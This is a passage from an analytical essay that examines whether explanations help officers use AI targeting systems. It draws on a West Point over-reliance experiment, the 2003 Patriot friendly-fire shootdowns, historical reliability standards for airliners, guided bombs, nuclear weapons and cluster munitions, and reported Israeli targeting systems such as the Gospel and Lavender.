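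Both groups had to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tails. They had ten or seven seconds for each one, and the harder pictures hid one of the features completely. After most first answers, they received advice that they could follow or ignore. The researchers varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether the advice was right. None of the participants received an explanation for the advice.

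In the easier trials, cadets were less than half as likely as the public to over-rely on the AI. They followed wrong advice in 3.9% of these trials, against 9.0% for the public, but these percentages include trials in which the advice was right. When the researchers looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and skill at the task, the estimates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that whatever protected cadets from over-reliance did not reduce under-reliance. That figure is probably too high. They describe counting only advice that contradicted a person's first answer, but 236 cadets, with five easier trials each and AI advice in four of nine conditions, would have had about 524 trials with AI advice of any kind, and they count 516. The total therefore seems to include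 trials in which people were already right, received correct advice and sensibly kept their answer.

Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was not, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. This supports the idea that evidence of reliability can make officers more willing to use a system even without an explanation. But the advice was right or wrong at random in this experiment, so the description had no bearing on its accuracy, and a false assurance about testing might have had the same effect.

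The comparison doesn't prove that military training caused the difference. Cadets knew more about AI, and in practice rounds they identified 77% of aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the public. The cadets took the survey three years after the public did, when chatbots had become common. They were also students with no combat experience, taking part for a little course credit.

The nine-country survey found that people with the least background in AI were somewhat averse to it, people with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course could therefore make an officer overconfident. Other military research has mostly measured attitudes. Kahn and colleagues cite studies by Lushenko and Sparrow in which service members trusted AI in theory but held conservative views about its proper use and oversight. Those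 studies help predict whether officers would welcome a system, but not whether an explanation would help them catch its mistakes.

Civilian results are a rough guide to combat at best. An online volunteer guessing whether a student will drop out has no training for the task and no stake in the result, while a ward manager has expertise but can plan weeks ahead. Soldiers follow drills, answer to commanders and face an enemy who may be trying to deceive them. The exact percentages won't apply to combat, but the tendency to skim explanations probably will, because officers often have even less time to read them.

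Over-reliance may also be worse with a good military system than with the mediocre ones used in many experiments. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more over-reliance errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. An officer who has seen the classifier identify 200 vehicles correctly in a row has little reason to study the explanation for the next one.

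### When use and error both rise

Suppose the drone classifier nominates 200 vehicles as launchers and is right about 170 of them. In this invented example, explanations persuade officers to accept more of its nominations:

| | Without explanations | With explanations | Accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right nominations accepted | 136 | 153 | 170 |
| Wrong nominations accepted | 12 | 21 | 30 |
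| Share of all nominations accepted | 74% | 87% | 100% |
| Share of accepted nominations that are wrong | 8.1% | 12.1% | 15% |
| Correct decisions out of 200 | 154 | 162 | 170 |

With explanations, officers accept 174 nominations instead of 148, which a programme manager who counts usage would call a success. Joint accuracy also improves, from 77% to 81%. But officers approve attacks on 21 vehicles that aren't launchers, up from 12, so 9 of the 26 extra nominations they accept are wrong.

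Accuracy is misleading here because it treats a missed launcher and a mistaken strike as equally bad. An officer would score highest by approving all 200 nominations without looking. With explanations, officers catch 17 more launchers but make 9 more mistaken strikes, so the explanations are worth having only if a mistaken strike is less than about 1.9 times as bad as a missed launcher (17 ÷ 9). Few commanders could defend a ratio that low if the vehicles struck by mistake are lorries with civilian drivers.

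Explanations reduce the share of accepted nominations that are wrong only if they increase acceptance of right nominations by a larger proportion than acceptance of wrong ones. Here the officers accept 12.5% more right nominations but 75% more wrong ones. They could have accepted at most 13 wrong nominations without raising the wrong share above 8.1%. A ministry testing an explanation display therefore has to include cases where the classifier is wrong and report the results for those cases separately.

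### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is an American air defence system that can identify and engage incoming missiles with little human help. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot. Between the two shootings, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that had locked onto it, though nobody was hurt.

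In the first case, the battery's screen showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at the crew. The system had sent the aircraft an electronic request to identify itself and received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired.

The British board of inquiry reported several causes in 2004. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery lacked some of its communications equipment, so the crew couldn't see the wider air traffic. Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles covered many types from around the world, and the board thought they should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. The army had trained the crew to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, but not to spot false alarms. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified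 the Tornado as its course changed.

Engineers had written Patriot's classification rules and could read them, so the rules were not opaque in the way a neural network is. A truthful explanation on the screen might have listed the aircraft's flight path and its failure to identify itself, which would probably have made the crew more willing to fire. The crew needed information from outside the system, such as the Tornado's planned route, or a warning that the rules were too broad for Iraq.

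In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It found that the system had done well against ballistic missiles, but that it ran largely automatically and operators had learned to trust its software. With about 60 Patriot units deployed and 41,000 coalition flights, even a very rare error was likely to happen. The board recommended better identification of friendly aircraft, a better shared air picture, and more human oversight and control of the system's major actions.

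According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), Patriot crews first tried to reduce automatic firing by keeping their launchers on standby, but this did not prevent the second fatal shooting. When a false missile track appeared on 2 April, a crew received an order to make the launchers ready. The system was still in automatic mode, so it fired. John Hawley, an army psychologist who led a later study of the incidents, recommended rethinking how crews share work with the automation and training them more thoroughly. In 2017 he was still warning that the training was inadequate. The army kept Patriot in service throughout, so the shootings mainly changed how it used the system.

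Rejecting correct information from an automated system can be even deadlier than trusting incorrect information. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. By Kahn and colleagues' account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Teaching the crew only to distrust automation would not have helped.

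### Training, familiarity and Wood's argument

DARPA designed its programme for end users, such as the analyst and the vehicle operator. The philosopher Nathan Wood thinks explanations mainly help engineers, and that operators need familiarity with a system instead. He argues that an explanation short enough to read in combat will leave out the subtle factors behind a decision.

Wood's larger worry is that explanations will weaken training. Commanders may assume that anyone who can read the explanations can operate the system, or that an operator trained on one system can switch to another. An army might find either assumption attractive because cutting training would save money and speed up fielding. But operators would then be less able to recognise which explanations needed checking.

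*AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood's later paper, extends the comparison with combat dogs by treating operators as "handlers". Handlers would be present while engineers trained the system and would try to trick or break it. They would decide when it was safe to use, take responsibility for what it did, and help technicians investigate afterwards. An officer might spend weeks showing the drone classifier lorries beside earth banks, under nets and in fog. Later, with a minute to decide, the officer could rely on a well-informed hunch.

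The comparison with dogs has limits, some of which Wood points out. A fault in networked software can affect many weapons at once, whereas a mistake in training one dog affects only that dog. Handlers may also become too attached to their machines. Wood cites a bomb-disposal soldier who ran about 50 metres under machine-gun fire to recover a robot.

Supporters of explanations can reply that familiarity mostly teaches people about failures they have already seen. DARPA's studies found explanations most useful in unusual cases and when the AI was wrong, which is where experience helps least. The StarCraft players had used their AI helper before anyone explained it, and many still misunderstood it badly. Some of them might have learned with more practice, but an army would want its operators to understand the system before a war.

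Software updates are a bigger difficulty for Wood's argument because the drone classifier, unlike a dog, can change overnight. A handler may spend months learning how it behaves, only for the supplier to retrain it and change that behavior. The Department of War's 30-day deadline for new commercial models would leave handlers little time to learn each one. If engineers could provide a reliable explanation of what had changed, handlers could use it to decide where to start.

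The Patriot shootings support both sides. The crew that shot down the Tornado was fully trained, so training alone did not prevent the mistake. But that training had taught the crew to trust the system and react fast, whereas Wood wants operators to look for the system's weaknesses. A crew that had spent a month trying to make Patriot mistake aircraft for missiles might have hesitated to fire.

Training and explanation may also work better together than either does alone. Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, model explanation as a search for an idea that both parties already understand. If the explainer knows N concepts and the listener shares K of them, finding a shared one takes on average this many attempts:

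N ÷ (K + 1)

Suppose the classifier's explanation tool can draw on 120 concepts and each attempt takes three seconds. An officer who shares 3 of them would need 30 attempts on average, or 90 seconds, which is more than the minute available. After training, an officer who shares 11 would need 10 attempts on average, or 30 seconds. This model is highly simplified and assumes that any shared concept is enough. In it, an honest explanation can fail for lack of time, leaving the officer to rely on trust, and training could prevent that.

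Wood partly agrees. Explanations could help a handler who already knows the system well, or they could create a false sense of security, and Wood thinks only research on real teams, with and without explanations, can show which happens more often. The West Point experiment would be easy to adapt for this. Half the cadets could spend a week trying to fool the aircraft-identification software, and half of those cadets and half of the rest could receive explanations. The researchers could count how often each of the four groups followed wrong advice and rejected right advice, then ask the cadets' commanders whether they would take the software to war with or without explanations.

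## Earlier technologies whose use depended on proven reliability

Nobody has yet tested experimentally whether explanations lead commanders to field a targeting system. Older technologies offer some indirect evidence, because their supporters also had to convince somebody that a dangerous machine was safe or accurate enough for wider use.

| | Twin-engine airliners | Guided bombs | Nuclear weapons | Cluster munitions |
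|---|---|---|---|---|
| What officials certified or measured | Engine shutdown rate, aircraft systems, airline maintenance | Accuracy against a known aim point | Chance of an accidental explosion; locks against unauthorised use | Share of bomblets that fail to explode |
| Who demanded it | Aviation regulators | Air forces, and politicians worried about civilian deaths | Members of Congress, weapons laboratories, the White House | The Pentagon, Congress, treaty members |
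| Use before | Within 60 minutes of an airport | About 8% of weapons dropped in 1991 | Thousands in Europe, without coded locks | Heavy use in several wars |
| Use after | 120 minutes, then 180 and beyond | About 68% in 2003 | More in Europe, with locks | Fewer purchases, then transfers to Ukraine and new orders |
| What else changed | Better engines, new long routes | Satellite navigation, weaker enemy air defences | Cold War crises, the arrival of long-range missiles | War in Ukraine, a shortage of shells |
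| Results or explanation? | Both | Results | Both | Results in US policy, design rules in the treaty |

### Twin-engine airliners

For decades American rules kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes of a suitable airport, at the speed they could fly on one engine, so a twin that lost an engine would depend on the other for an hour at most. Air & Space Magazine's *Moments-Milestones Old Faithful* describes how twins crossing the Atlantic had to zigzag to stay near airports in Iceland and Greenland. Aircraft with more engines could fly direct.

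The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American airlines, relaxed the limit in stages as engines improved and airlines asked for longer routes. Its *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) gives the history and most of the conditions. The last shutdown rate in the table comes from SKYbrary's *Extended Range Operations*, an aviation safety guide.

| Maximum time from an airport | First allowed | Shutdowns allowed per 1,000 engine-hours |
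|---|---|---|
| 75 minutes | 1977, in the Caribbean | – |
| 120 minutes | 1985 | About 0.05 |
| 180 minutes | 1988 | 0.02 |
| 207 minutes | 2000, in the North Pacific, when conditions ruled out 180 | As for 180 |
| More than 180 minutes, on a wider range of routes | 2007 | Under 0.01 |

Regulators later cleared the Boeing 777 for 330 minutes and the Airbus A350 for 370, according to AeroXplorer's *How ETOPS Changed Long-Haul Flying Forever*.

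A rate of 0.02 means one shutdown in 50,000 engine-hours. Manufacturers normally had to collect at least 250,000 engine-hours of airline service before the FAA would assess a combination of aircraft and engine. The airline also needed its own approval. It usually had to fly that combination for a year before it could go to 120 minutes, and for another year at 120 minutes before it could go to 180.

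A simple calculation shows why the regulator could allow longer distances without accepting more risk. Suppose each engine fails independently at a rate of r per hour, the flight lasts T hours, and a crew that loses one engine needs D hours to reach an airport. The chance of losing both engines is then roughly:

2rT × rD = 2r²TD

For an eight-hour flight, the estimated risk of both engines failing is about 8 in 100 million at the 120-minute standard and about 2 in 100 million at the 180-minute standard. Airlines could fly 50% farther from an airport while the estimated risk fell by three-quarters, because the 180-minute standard requires a lower engine failure rate and the risk depends on the square of that rate. The calculation fails if one mistake can stop both engines, such as a mechanic fitting the same part wrongly on each, so the FAA also limits maintenance work on both engines at once.

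The FAA required more than a low shutdown rate. It also assessed why engines had shut down and used the causes to list the fixes that aircraft had to have before flying the longer routes. If a type's worldwide rate rose above the limit, the manufacturers had to explain their response, and the FAA could withdraw approval.

Knowing why engines shut down mattered most when there was little data. At a limit of 0.01 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours, an airline with 100 twin-engine planes, each flying ten hours a day, could have seven shutdowns in a year without exceeding the limit. An airline with ten such planes would exceed it after one shutdown and remain over it for a year. The FAA therefore promised not to withdraw an airline's approval solely because of a high rate, and to look for a common cause first.

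The Boeing 777 had no service record when Boeing asked for approval to fly it up to 180 minutes from a diversion airport from the day of delivery. The FAA agreed to accept other evidence instead. Boeing had to show that the 777 lacked the design flaws that had caused failures in earlier aircraft, pass demanding ground and flight tests, and run a system for finding and fixing problems early. European regulators were less convinced and limited their airlines to 120 minutes for the first year.

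This is probably the best example in this section of an explanation speeding adoption. American airlines avoided a long wait partly because engineers understood why older aircraft had failed. But the explanation was accompanied by extensive testing, and nobody can say whether the FAA would have accepted the explanation alone.

Twin-engine airliners made fewer than 1,000 of these extended flights a month in 1985 and more than 1,000 a day in 2004, while their engine shutdown rate fell by more than half. The FAA gives its own requirements much of the credit, since manufacturers worked hard to stay below the limit. But engines had been improving before 1985, and airlines had commercial reasons to want reliable ones. The shutdown rate also left out some dangers. In 2001 a twin-engine airliner ran out of fuel over the Atlantic because the crew had not noticed a fuel leak, and it had to land without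 power. The 2007 rule added a requirement for a low-fuel warning.

Airlines with three- and four-engine aircraft objected when the FAA proposed rules for them similar to those for twin-engine aircraft. The standard had opened long routes to operators of twins, but these airlines already flew those routes, so it would only add to their costs. They argued that 35 years of experience showed the rules to be unnecessary and far too expensive. The FAA dropped the special maintenance programme for their aircraft and exempted their cargo flights from most of the rule.

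### Guided bombs

The US Air Force did not fully embrace laser-guided bombs until the 1991 Gulf War, long after they had proved effective in combat. Watts (2007), in *Six Decades of Guided Munitions and Battle Networks*, reports that nearly half hit their targets in the first combat trials in 1968, and that they typically landed within 10 to 15 feet of the aim point. They were highly effective over North Vietnam in 1972. Cloud and rain could block the laser, a real drawback in Europe, but Watts also blames the delay on the culture of fighter pilots, who took pride in their skill at dive-bombing.

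The Sparrow air-to-air missile stayed in service despite usually failing, whereas a bomb that worked waited nearly two decades for acceptance. American crews fired more than 600 Sparrows over Southeast Asia, and fewer than 10% destroyed their targets. The air force and navy kept the missile because they had no good unguided weapon for hitting a manoeuvring aircraft at that range. By 1991, better electronics had made it effective.

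The guided share of weapons used in war rose quickly after 1991. GAO's *Military Operations* (2004) puts it at about 8% in the 1991 Gulf War and 68% in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. *Presisjonsstyrte våpen i de senere års konflikter*, from Norway's defence research institute, FFI, gives a similar 7–8% for 1991. The usual estimates for the campaigns between those two wars are around 30% for Kosovo in 1999 and more than half for Afghanistan in 2001. The rise wasn't steady, however. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes Paul Kaminski, then the Pentagon's top weapons official, as saying that more than 90% of the weapons American forces used in Bosnia in 1995 were guided. Kaminski also gave a figure of only 2% for 1991, so the counting methods evidently differ.

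The guided share of weapons used rose between 1991 and 2003 mostly because American forces dropped far fewer unguided bombs, in a shorter war with different aims. They used about 17,000 guided weapons in 1991 and about 18,000 in 2003, while the number of unguided weapons fell from roughly 200,000 to fewer than 10,000.

Accuracy was only one reason for the shift. The Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM), a kit that steers an ordinary bomb by satellite navigation, worked in any weather. A JDAM cost about $21,000 to $28,000, compared with $2,000 to $8,700 for an unguided bomb, but one could often replace many unguided bombs. Crews could also release it from above the reach of most air defences. In 1999 only the B-2 bomber could carry it. By 2001 it was available on practically every American combat aircraft, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Precision*.

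Watts reports that half the JDAM bombs dropped in the weapon's first war landed within about 4 metres of the aim point, compared with 9.6 metres in tests. Reports of success were less trustworthy for the F-117 stealth bomber. The Pentagon, the air force and the main contractor claimed that 80% of its bombs had hit their targets in 1991, but GAO put the rate at between 41% and 60%. By then the Pentagon had cited the performance of laser-guided bombs and stealth aircraft in planning later purchases, as GAO noted in another report on the air war. Buyers can act only on how reliable they believe a weapon is, and they may believe it is much more reliable than it really is.

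Even a perfectly accurate bomb can hit the wrong target. In May 1999 a B-2 dropped JDAMs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The bombs hit where the crew had aimed them, but American intelligence officers had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav arms agency. Serbian forces also built decoy tanks out of milk cartons, which were hard to recognise as fakes from high altitude. *Off Target*, a 2003 Human Rights Watch investigation, found that none of the 50 American air strikes on senior Iraqi leaders that year killed the intended person. Planners had often worked from satellite-phone locations that were accurate only to within about 100 metres.

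### More careful strikes, or more of them?

As bombs became more accurate, armed forces developed formal ways to estimate collateral damage, the military term for harm to civilians and their property. Planners consider the weapon, its fuse, the angle of attack, nearby buildings and the number of people likely to be inside. By 2009 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff had set out a five-level method, in which planners moved to a more detailed assessment when a simpler one could not rule out harm to civilians. Only the fifth level includes an estimate of casualties. The higher the expected harm, the more senior the officer who has to approve the strike.

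These estimates serve as an approval step and leave a record of why someone thought a strike acceptable. In the 2003 war, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had to approve any air strike that planners expected to kill more than 30 civilians. That July, the *New York Times* reported that commanders had proposed more than 50 such strikes and received approval for all of them. The count of approvals doesn't show whether the step was a formality or whether planners had already dropped worse proposals, or changed the bomb or the time of day to bring an estimate below 30.

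Supporters of precision weapons point to the harm that each strike avoids. Critics reply that leaders order more strikes when each one seems less harmful. Samuel Moyn, a legal historian, argued more broadly in *Humane* (2021) that efforts to make American wars less cruel have helped make them endless.

Both sides may be right, since total harm is the number of strikes multiplied by the average harm per strike. If precision cuts the harm per strike by 75%, total harm falls as long as leaders order fewer than four times as many strikes. Without precision weapons, leaders might also have ordered the same strikes with less precise ones. The United States bombed Vietnam on an enormous scale, mostly with unguided bombs, so the lack of precision did little to restrain it there.

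Kosovo is a better case for the critics. Air & Space Forces Magazine, which strongly favours air power, argues that NATO's leaders would probably not have attempted the campaign if the wars of 1991 and 1995 had not convinced them that they could control the destruction. If so, precision made the whole campaign possible. Human Rights Watch later counted about 500 civilian deaths from NATO's bombing, and reducing the harm per strike cannot offset deaths in a campaign that would otherwise not have happened. NATO's supporters would also count the lives they believe the campaign saved in Kosovo, but that number depends on what Serbian forces would have done without it.

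Throughout this, politicians and commanders wanted to know where the bombs would land. They did not need an explanation of how the guidance worked, though engineers could have given one.

### Nuclear weapons

Armed forces want a nuclear weapon to work whenever the president orders its use and never at any other time. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the "always/never" dilemma. Coded locks mainly guard against unauthorised use, while safety standards guard against accidents such as fires and crashes.

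The United States began stationing nuclear weapons in Europe in 1954. In late 1960 members of Congress's atomic energy committee toured NATO bases and found American bombs loaded on allied aircraft, in one case guarded by a single American sentry. They doubted that this was safe or that it met the legal requirement for American custody. Engineers at the Sandia weapons laboratory had been working on an electromechanical lock, and in June 1962 President Kennedy ordered such locks for the nuclear weapons assigned to NATO. The locks, called permissive action links, stop anyone from arming a weapon without the right code. Later versions also disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts.

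The Pentagon set numerical safety standards for nuclear weapons in 1968. In normal storage and handling, the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion had to be below one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime. In an accident such as a fire or plane crash, it had to be below one in a million. A separate rule, "one-point safety", requires that if an explosion starts at a single point in the conventional explosives around the nuclear core, the chance of a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT must be no more than one in a million.

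Trial and error cannot show that a weapon would produce a nuclear explosion in fewer than one in a million accidents. By the usual statistical rule for tests with no failures, that would take about three million accidents without a nuclear explosion. Engineers therefore had to base their case on how the weapon works. In modern American designs, a barrier keeps electrical energy away from the detonators. A "strong link" in the barrier opens only for a particular pattern of signals that a fire or short circuit is extremely unlikely to produce. A "weak link" contains a part that the weapon needs to fire, and heat destroys that part before the strong link can fail. Engineers can test each component in an oven, but the claim about the whole weapon depends on understanding how the components fail together.

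Locks plausibly made dispersed weapons acceptable in Europe. Without them, the committee's objections might have forced the United States to pull weapons back from allied bases or guard them much more heavily. The locks let allied aircraft stay on alert, and the American arsenal in Europe grew to about 7,300 weapons by 1971. Scott Sagan, who studies nuclear accidents, warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra safety measures can encourage managers to take more risk because a system seems safer. A similar worry arose after 2001, when American officials considered helping Pakistan secure its arsenal. Outside experts believed Pakistan kept its warheads apart from its missiles, and some feared that better locks would make it more comfortable keeping the weapons assembled.

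The evidence against the argument is also substantial. Thousands of weapons had reached Europe before the locks did. The Strategic Air Command, which ran America's long-range bombers and land-based missiles, resisted locks because it feared they would delay a launch. In the 1960s it kept armed bombers in the air around the clock without locks on their weapons. Missile submarines did not get comparable coded controls until the 1990s. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said the command kept the codes for its Minuteman missiles at all zeros until 1977, though the air force denies this. In all of these cases, leaders kept the weapons ready for use to deter a Soviet attack, with or without locks.

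Accidents did more than the safety standards to limit readiness. Bombers carrying hydrogen bombs crashed near Palomares in Spain in 1966 and near Thule in Greenland in 1968. Conventional explosives in some of the bombs went off and scattered plutonium but caused no nuclear explosion. The air force ended its airborne alert after Thule. By then it also had hundreds of long-range missiles, so it needed the flights less.

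The standards could limit the use of weapons, but only slowly. Sandia engineers warned in the 1970s that some older warheads fell short of them. One was on a short-range missile that bombers carried on alert, and nobody could be confident how the warhead would behave in a fire. The Pentagon took the missile off alert only in 1990, when the Cold War was almost over.

### Cluster munitions

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of bomblets. Some fail to explode and can kill people who pick them up years later. In June 2008 the Pentagon decided that from 2019 its forces could use only cluster munitions that left less than 1% of their bomblets unexploded. The Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2024) notes that nobody could waive this rule. The rule would have removed nearly the whole American stockpile from service by the end of 2018, according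 to Human Rights Watch's *US Embraces Cluster Munitions* (2017).

At first the rule curbed purchases of cluster munitions. In December 2008 the army decided to stop buying a rocket warhead whose bomblets failed up to 5% of the time, and it later bought alternative warheads. The air force developed bombs that scatter metal fragments over an area but leave no bomblets, and Janes links these bombs to the Pentagon's policy. From 2009 Congress also allowed exports of cluster munitions only if no more than 1% of their bomblets would fail "across the range of intended operational environments".

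American forces had other reasons to avoid these weapons, including international criticism and the kind of wars they were fighting. They had largely stopped using them before the deadline. Officials have said the last use was in Iraq in 2003, while Human Rights Watch dates it to 2009.

The Pentagon abandoned the deadline in November 2017, thirteen months before it would have taken effect. A spokesman, Tom Crosson, said in the news report *Pentagon puts off planned ban on use of cluster bombs* that the military could not produce bombs with failure rates of 1% or less. The new policy let senior commanders use the old weapons in extreme situations and set no date for replacing them. In it, the Pentagon blamed several years of underinvestment in replacements and pointed to new threats. Pentagon leaders also argued that the weapons might be needed in a war with North Korea. Newly purchased munitions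 still had to meet the 1% standard or have "advanced features" that reduce the danger from duds.

### The 2.35% figure

In July 2023 the Biden administration agreed to send Ukraine artillery shells filled with bomblets. Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, said that fewer than 2.35% of the bomblets would fail to explode, based on five tests between 1998 and 2020. Inside Defense reported that Kahl contrasted this with a failure rate of 30–40% for Russia's cluster munitions. Ukraine also promised in writing not to use the shells in towns where civilians lived, and agreed to record where it fired them.

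The weapons' failure rate was more than twice the legal limit for exports, so President Biden's officials used a separate power that lets a president provide military aid regardless of such restrictions. Although the failure rate should have blocked the transfer, officials cited it in their public case for the transfer, comparing it with the rate for Russia's weapons instead of the American standard.

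The failure rate of US cluster munitions probably did not cause the decision to send them to Ukraine. Ukraine had been asking for them since 2022, and leading members of four congressional committees had urged the administration to send them in March 2023. The pressing problem was a shortage of ordinary shells. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Says Ukraine Gives Cluster Munitions Assurances* reports that National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan said Ukraine was vulnerable to Russian counterattacks without enough artillery, and called this "the thinking behind our decision". The failure rate may still have made the decision easier to defend. A week after the decision, the House of Representatives rejected a ban on the transfers by 276 votes to 147.

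Later transfers included long-range missiles and glide bombs with cluster warheads. Five notices that the State Department sent Congress between October and December 2024 gave the maximum value of the munitions but no other details, such as failure rates.

Tests often greatly underestimate how many bomblets will fail to explode. Soft ground, trees, age and damage make duds more likely. Manufacturers usually claim dud rates of 2–5%, while the people who clear the bomblets often report 10–30%. At a rate of 2.35%, two of the shells sent to Ukraine would leave about three live grenades on the ground. Oman Observer's *Cluster weapons U.S. is Sending Ukraine often fail to detonate* says observers have recorded rates seven times higher in combat, at which two shells would leave about 20.

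### A treaty with a technical exemption

Most of the world's governments chose to ban cluster munitions rather than limit their failure rate. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions forbids members to use, make, transfer or stockpile them. A munition falls outside the treaty's definition only if it contains fewer than ten bomblets and each bomblet weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and engage a single target, and has both an electronic self-destruct mechanism and an electronic way of deactivating itself.

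These are conditions on design, which an inspector can check without test-firing the weapon. Experience in Lebanon had undermined the alternative of relying on a claimed failure rate. The maker of Israel's M85 bomblet, which had a self-destruct feature, claimed a hazardous dud rate below 0.1%. After the 2006 war, researchers from Norwegian People's Aid found that about 10% had failed to explode. The Intercept's *Pentagon Inks Massive $200 Million Deal to Buy Controversial Cluster Weapons* (2026) compares the two figures.

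A weapon can satisfy one of the two approaches but not the other. The American CBU-105 bomb releases 40 small vehicle-seeking warheads. The Congressional Research Service lists it as meeting the 1% standard, but its warheads are too numerous and too light for the treaty's exemption. The German SMArt 155 shell, which carries only two large warheads, qualifies for the exemption.

The exemption is also relevant to the debate about autonomous weapons, because SMArt's warheads descend over an area, scan the ground and fire at any vehicle their sensors recognise, with no further human decision. A treaty meant to protect civilians therefore allows weapons that select their own targets, partly because they do so more precisely. This doesn't prove that the exemption increased their use. Germany had SMArt in service years before the treaty, and fewer governments might have signed a total ban. But treaty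 members can buy such shells without violating it, and Germany sent some to Ukraine in 2022.

### New orders since 2024

Lithuania left the treaty after a parliamentary vote in July 2024, becoming the first country to withdraw from a humanitarian disarmament treaty. Its defence minister told parliament that a country preparing to defend itself should not rule out weapons in advance. Bomblet reliability had not changed, but Lithuania feared an attack by Russia, which had never joined the treaty.

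The 1% limit on dud rates, which once threatened to end American use of cluster munitions, now helps the US Army defend buying more of them. In September 2025 the Pentagon signed a $210 million contract with Tomer, an Israeli state-owned company, for a new cluster shell, the XM1208. Each shell releases nine bomblets that explode in the air and scatter 1,200 pieces of tungsten apiece. IMI Systems, another Israeli state-owned company, originally developed the shell, which is designed to have a dud rate below 1%. The US Army, which adopted and renamed it, says it has passed all the required tests, but nobody has published a failure rate from combat. The army also plans an anti-armour version and hopes to make 30,000 cluster shells a year, according to Military Times' *US Army wants to manufacture 30,000 155mm cluster shells per year* (2025).

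Critics reject the standard itself. Human Rights Watch's *US* (2026), a response to the contract, argues that bomblets can't distinguish soldiers from civilians when they land, whatever the dud rate. Humanity & Inclusion, an aid organisation, told The Intercept that even a 1% rate would leave large numbers of lethal duds. At that rate, a million bomblets would leave 10,000 duds.

### Applying the cases to opaque AI

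Engineers understood all four technologies, so the cases can't show how officials would treat a machine that nobody can explain. When a jet engine fails, a mechanic can take it apart, find the cracked blade and recommend a different alloy. The FAA's whole process relied on this kind of diagnosis as well as on results, so airliners don't show that regulators accept opaque systems on results alone. The supplier of the drone classifier, by contrast, might know only that the network had mislabelled a lorry, and its usual remedy, retraining, could introduce new mistakes.

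Nuclear safety suggests that explanation matters most when the acceptable error rate is too low to confirm by testing. A tester can show with about 300 error-free trials that the classifier mislabels fewer than 1% of lorries, without knowing how it works. For an automated system whose mistake could start a war, the acceptable rate might be one in a million or lower. Officials would then have to rely on understanding the design, or refuse to approve the system.

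Expanding a system's use in steps, as the FAA did, also requires reliable reports of failure. Pilots always notice when an engine stops, but an officer who mistakenly approves a strike on a lorry carrying drainpipes may never learn of the error, especially if the unit moves on and nobody inspects the wreck. GAO found that assessments of bomb damage in Iraq in 2003 could not keep up with the fighting. Without such assessments, a year of apparently successful strikes would be weak grounds for letting the classifier work near towns.

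Military standards are also weak because the organisation that sets them usually wants the weapon. The FAA, by contrast, did not run an airline. The Pentagon wrote the 1% rule, gave nobody the power to waive it, and then replaced it when its own forces could not comply. The army likewise kept Patriot in service after the 2003 shootdowns. A defence ministry could just as easily drop an explainability requirement it had imposed on itself in a crisis.

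These four cases also can't show how often a demand for proof of reliability keeps a weapon out of service, because all four technologies entered service and stayed there. Any weapons that standards stopped early would be much harder to find, and many of their records would be secret.

These cases suggest that a standard is likely to speed adoption when a technology is already restricted and the regulator will lift the restriction in return for evidence. Twin-engine aircraft gained from the FAA's rules for this reason. Airlines with four-engine aircraft faced no such limit, so they gained almost nothing. American rules already let an officer use an opaque classifier as decision support without senior review, so its supplier, much like the four-engine airlines, has little to gain from explaining it. A munition built around the same classifier does need senior approval, and a good explanation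 could help secure it.

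## AI targeting systems used in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran

Armed forces have used AI to find or hit targets in several recent wars, and the systems mostly gave users no explanation for particular outputs. Governments have confirmed that the main systems exist and have sometimes disclosed how many targets they helped to find. Most of the public information about errors and review times comes from soldiers who spoke anonymously.

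### Israel: the Gospel and Lavender

The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings and other structures to attack. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) say they first used it in operations in 2021. It draws on hundreds of algorithms that search satellite images, intercepted messages and other data. One algorithm looked for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide digging, according to a December 2024 investigation by The Washington Post.

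Lavender reportedly gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) describes the probable method, "positive unlabeled learning". Engineers give the software data on suspected militants and on a much larger population whose status is unknown, and it looks for people who resemble the suspects. Being in a chat group with a suspect or often changing phones might raise a score. Officers choose the score above which someone can become a target.

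Most of the figures on Lavender come from *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call that drew on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers.

| Claim | Who makes it | The military's position |
|---|---|---|
| The Gospel had helped the military bomb 12,000 targets by 2 November 2023 | The military, in a press release | Its own figure |
| Output in Gaza rose from 50 new targets a year to 100 a day | Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, on the record | Says its tools do not generate targets on their own |
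| Lavender flagged up to 37,000 people | Four anonymous officers | Denies having a kill list |
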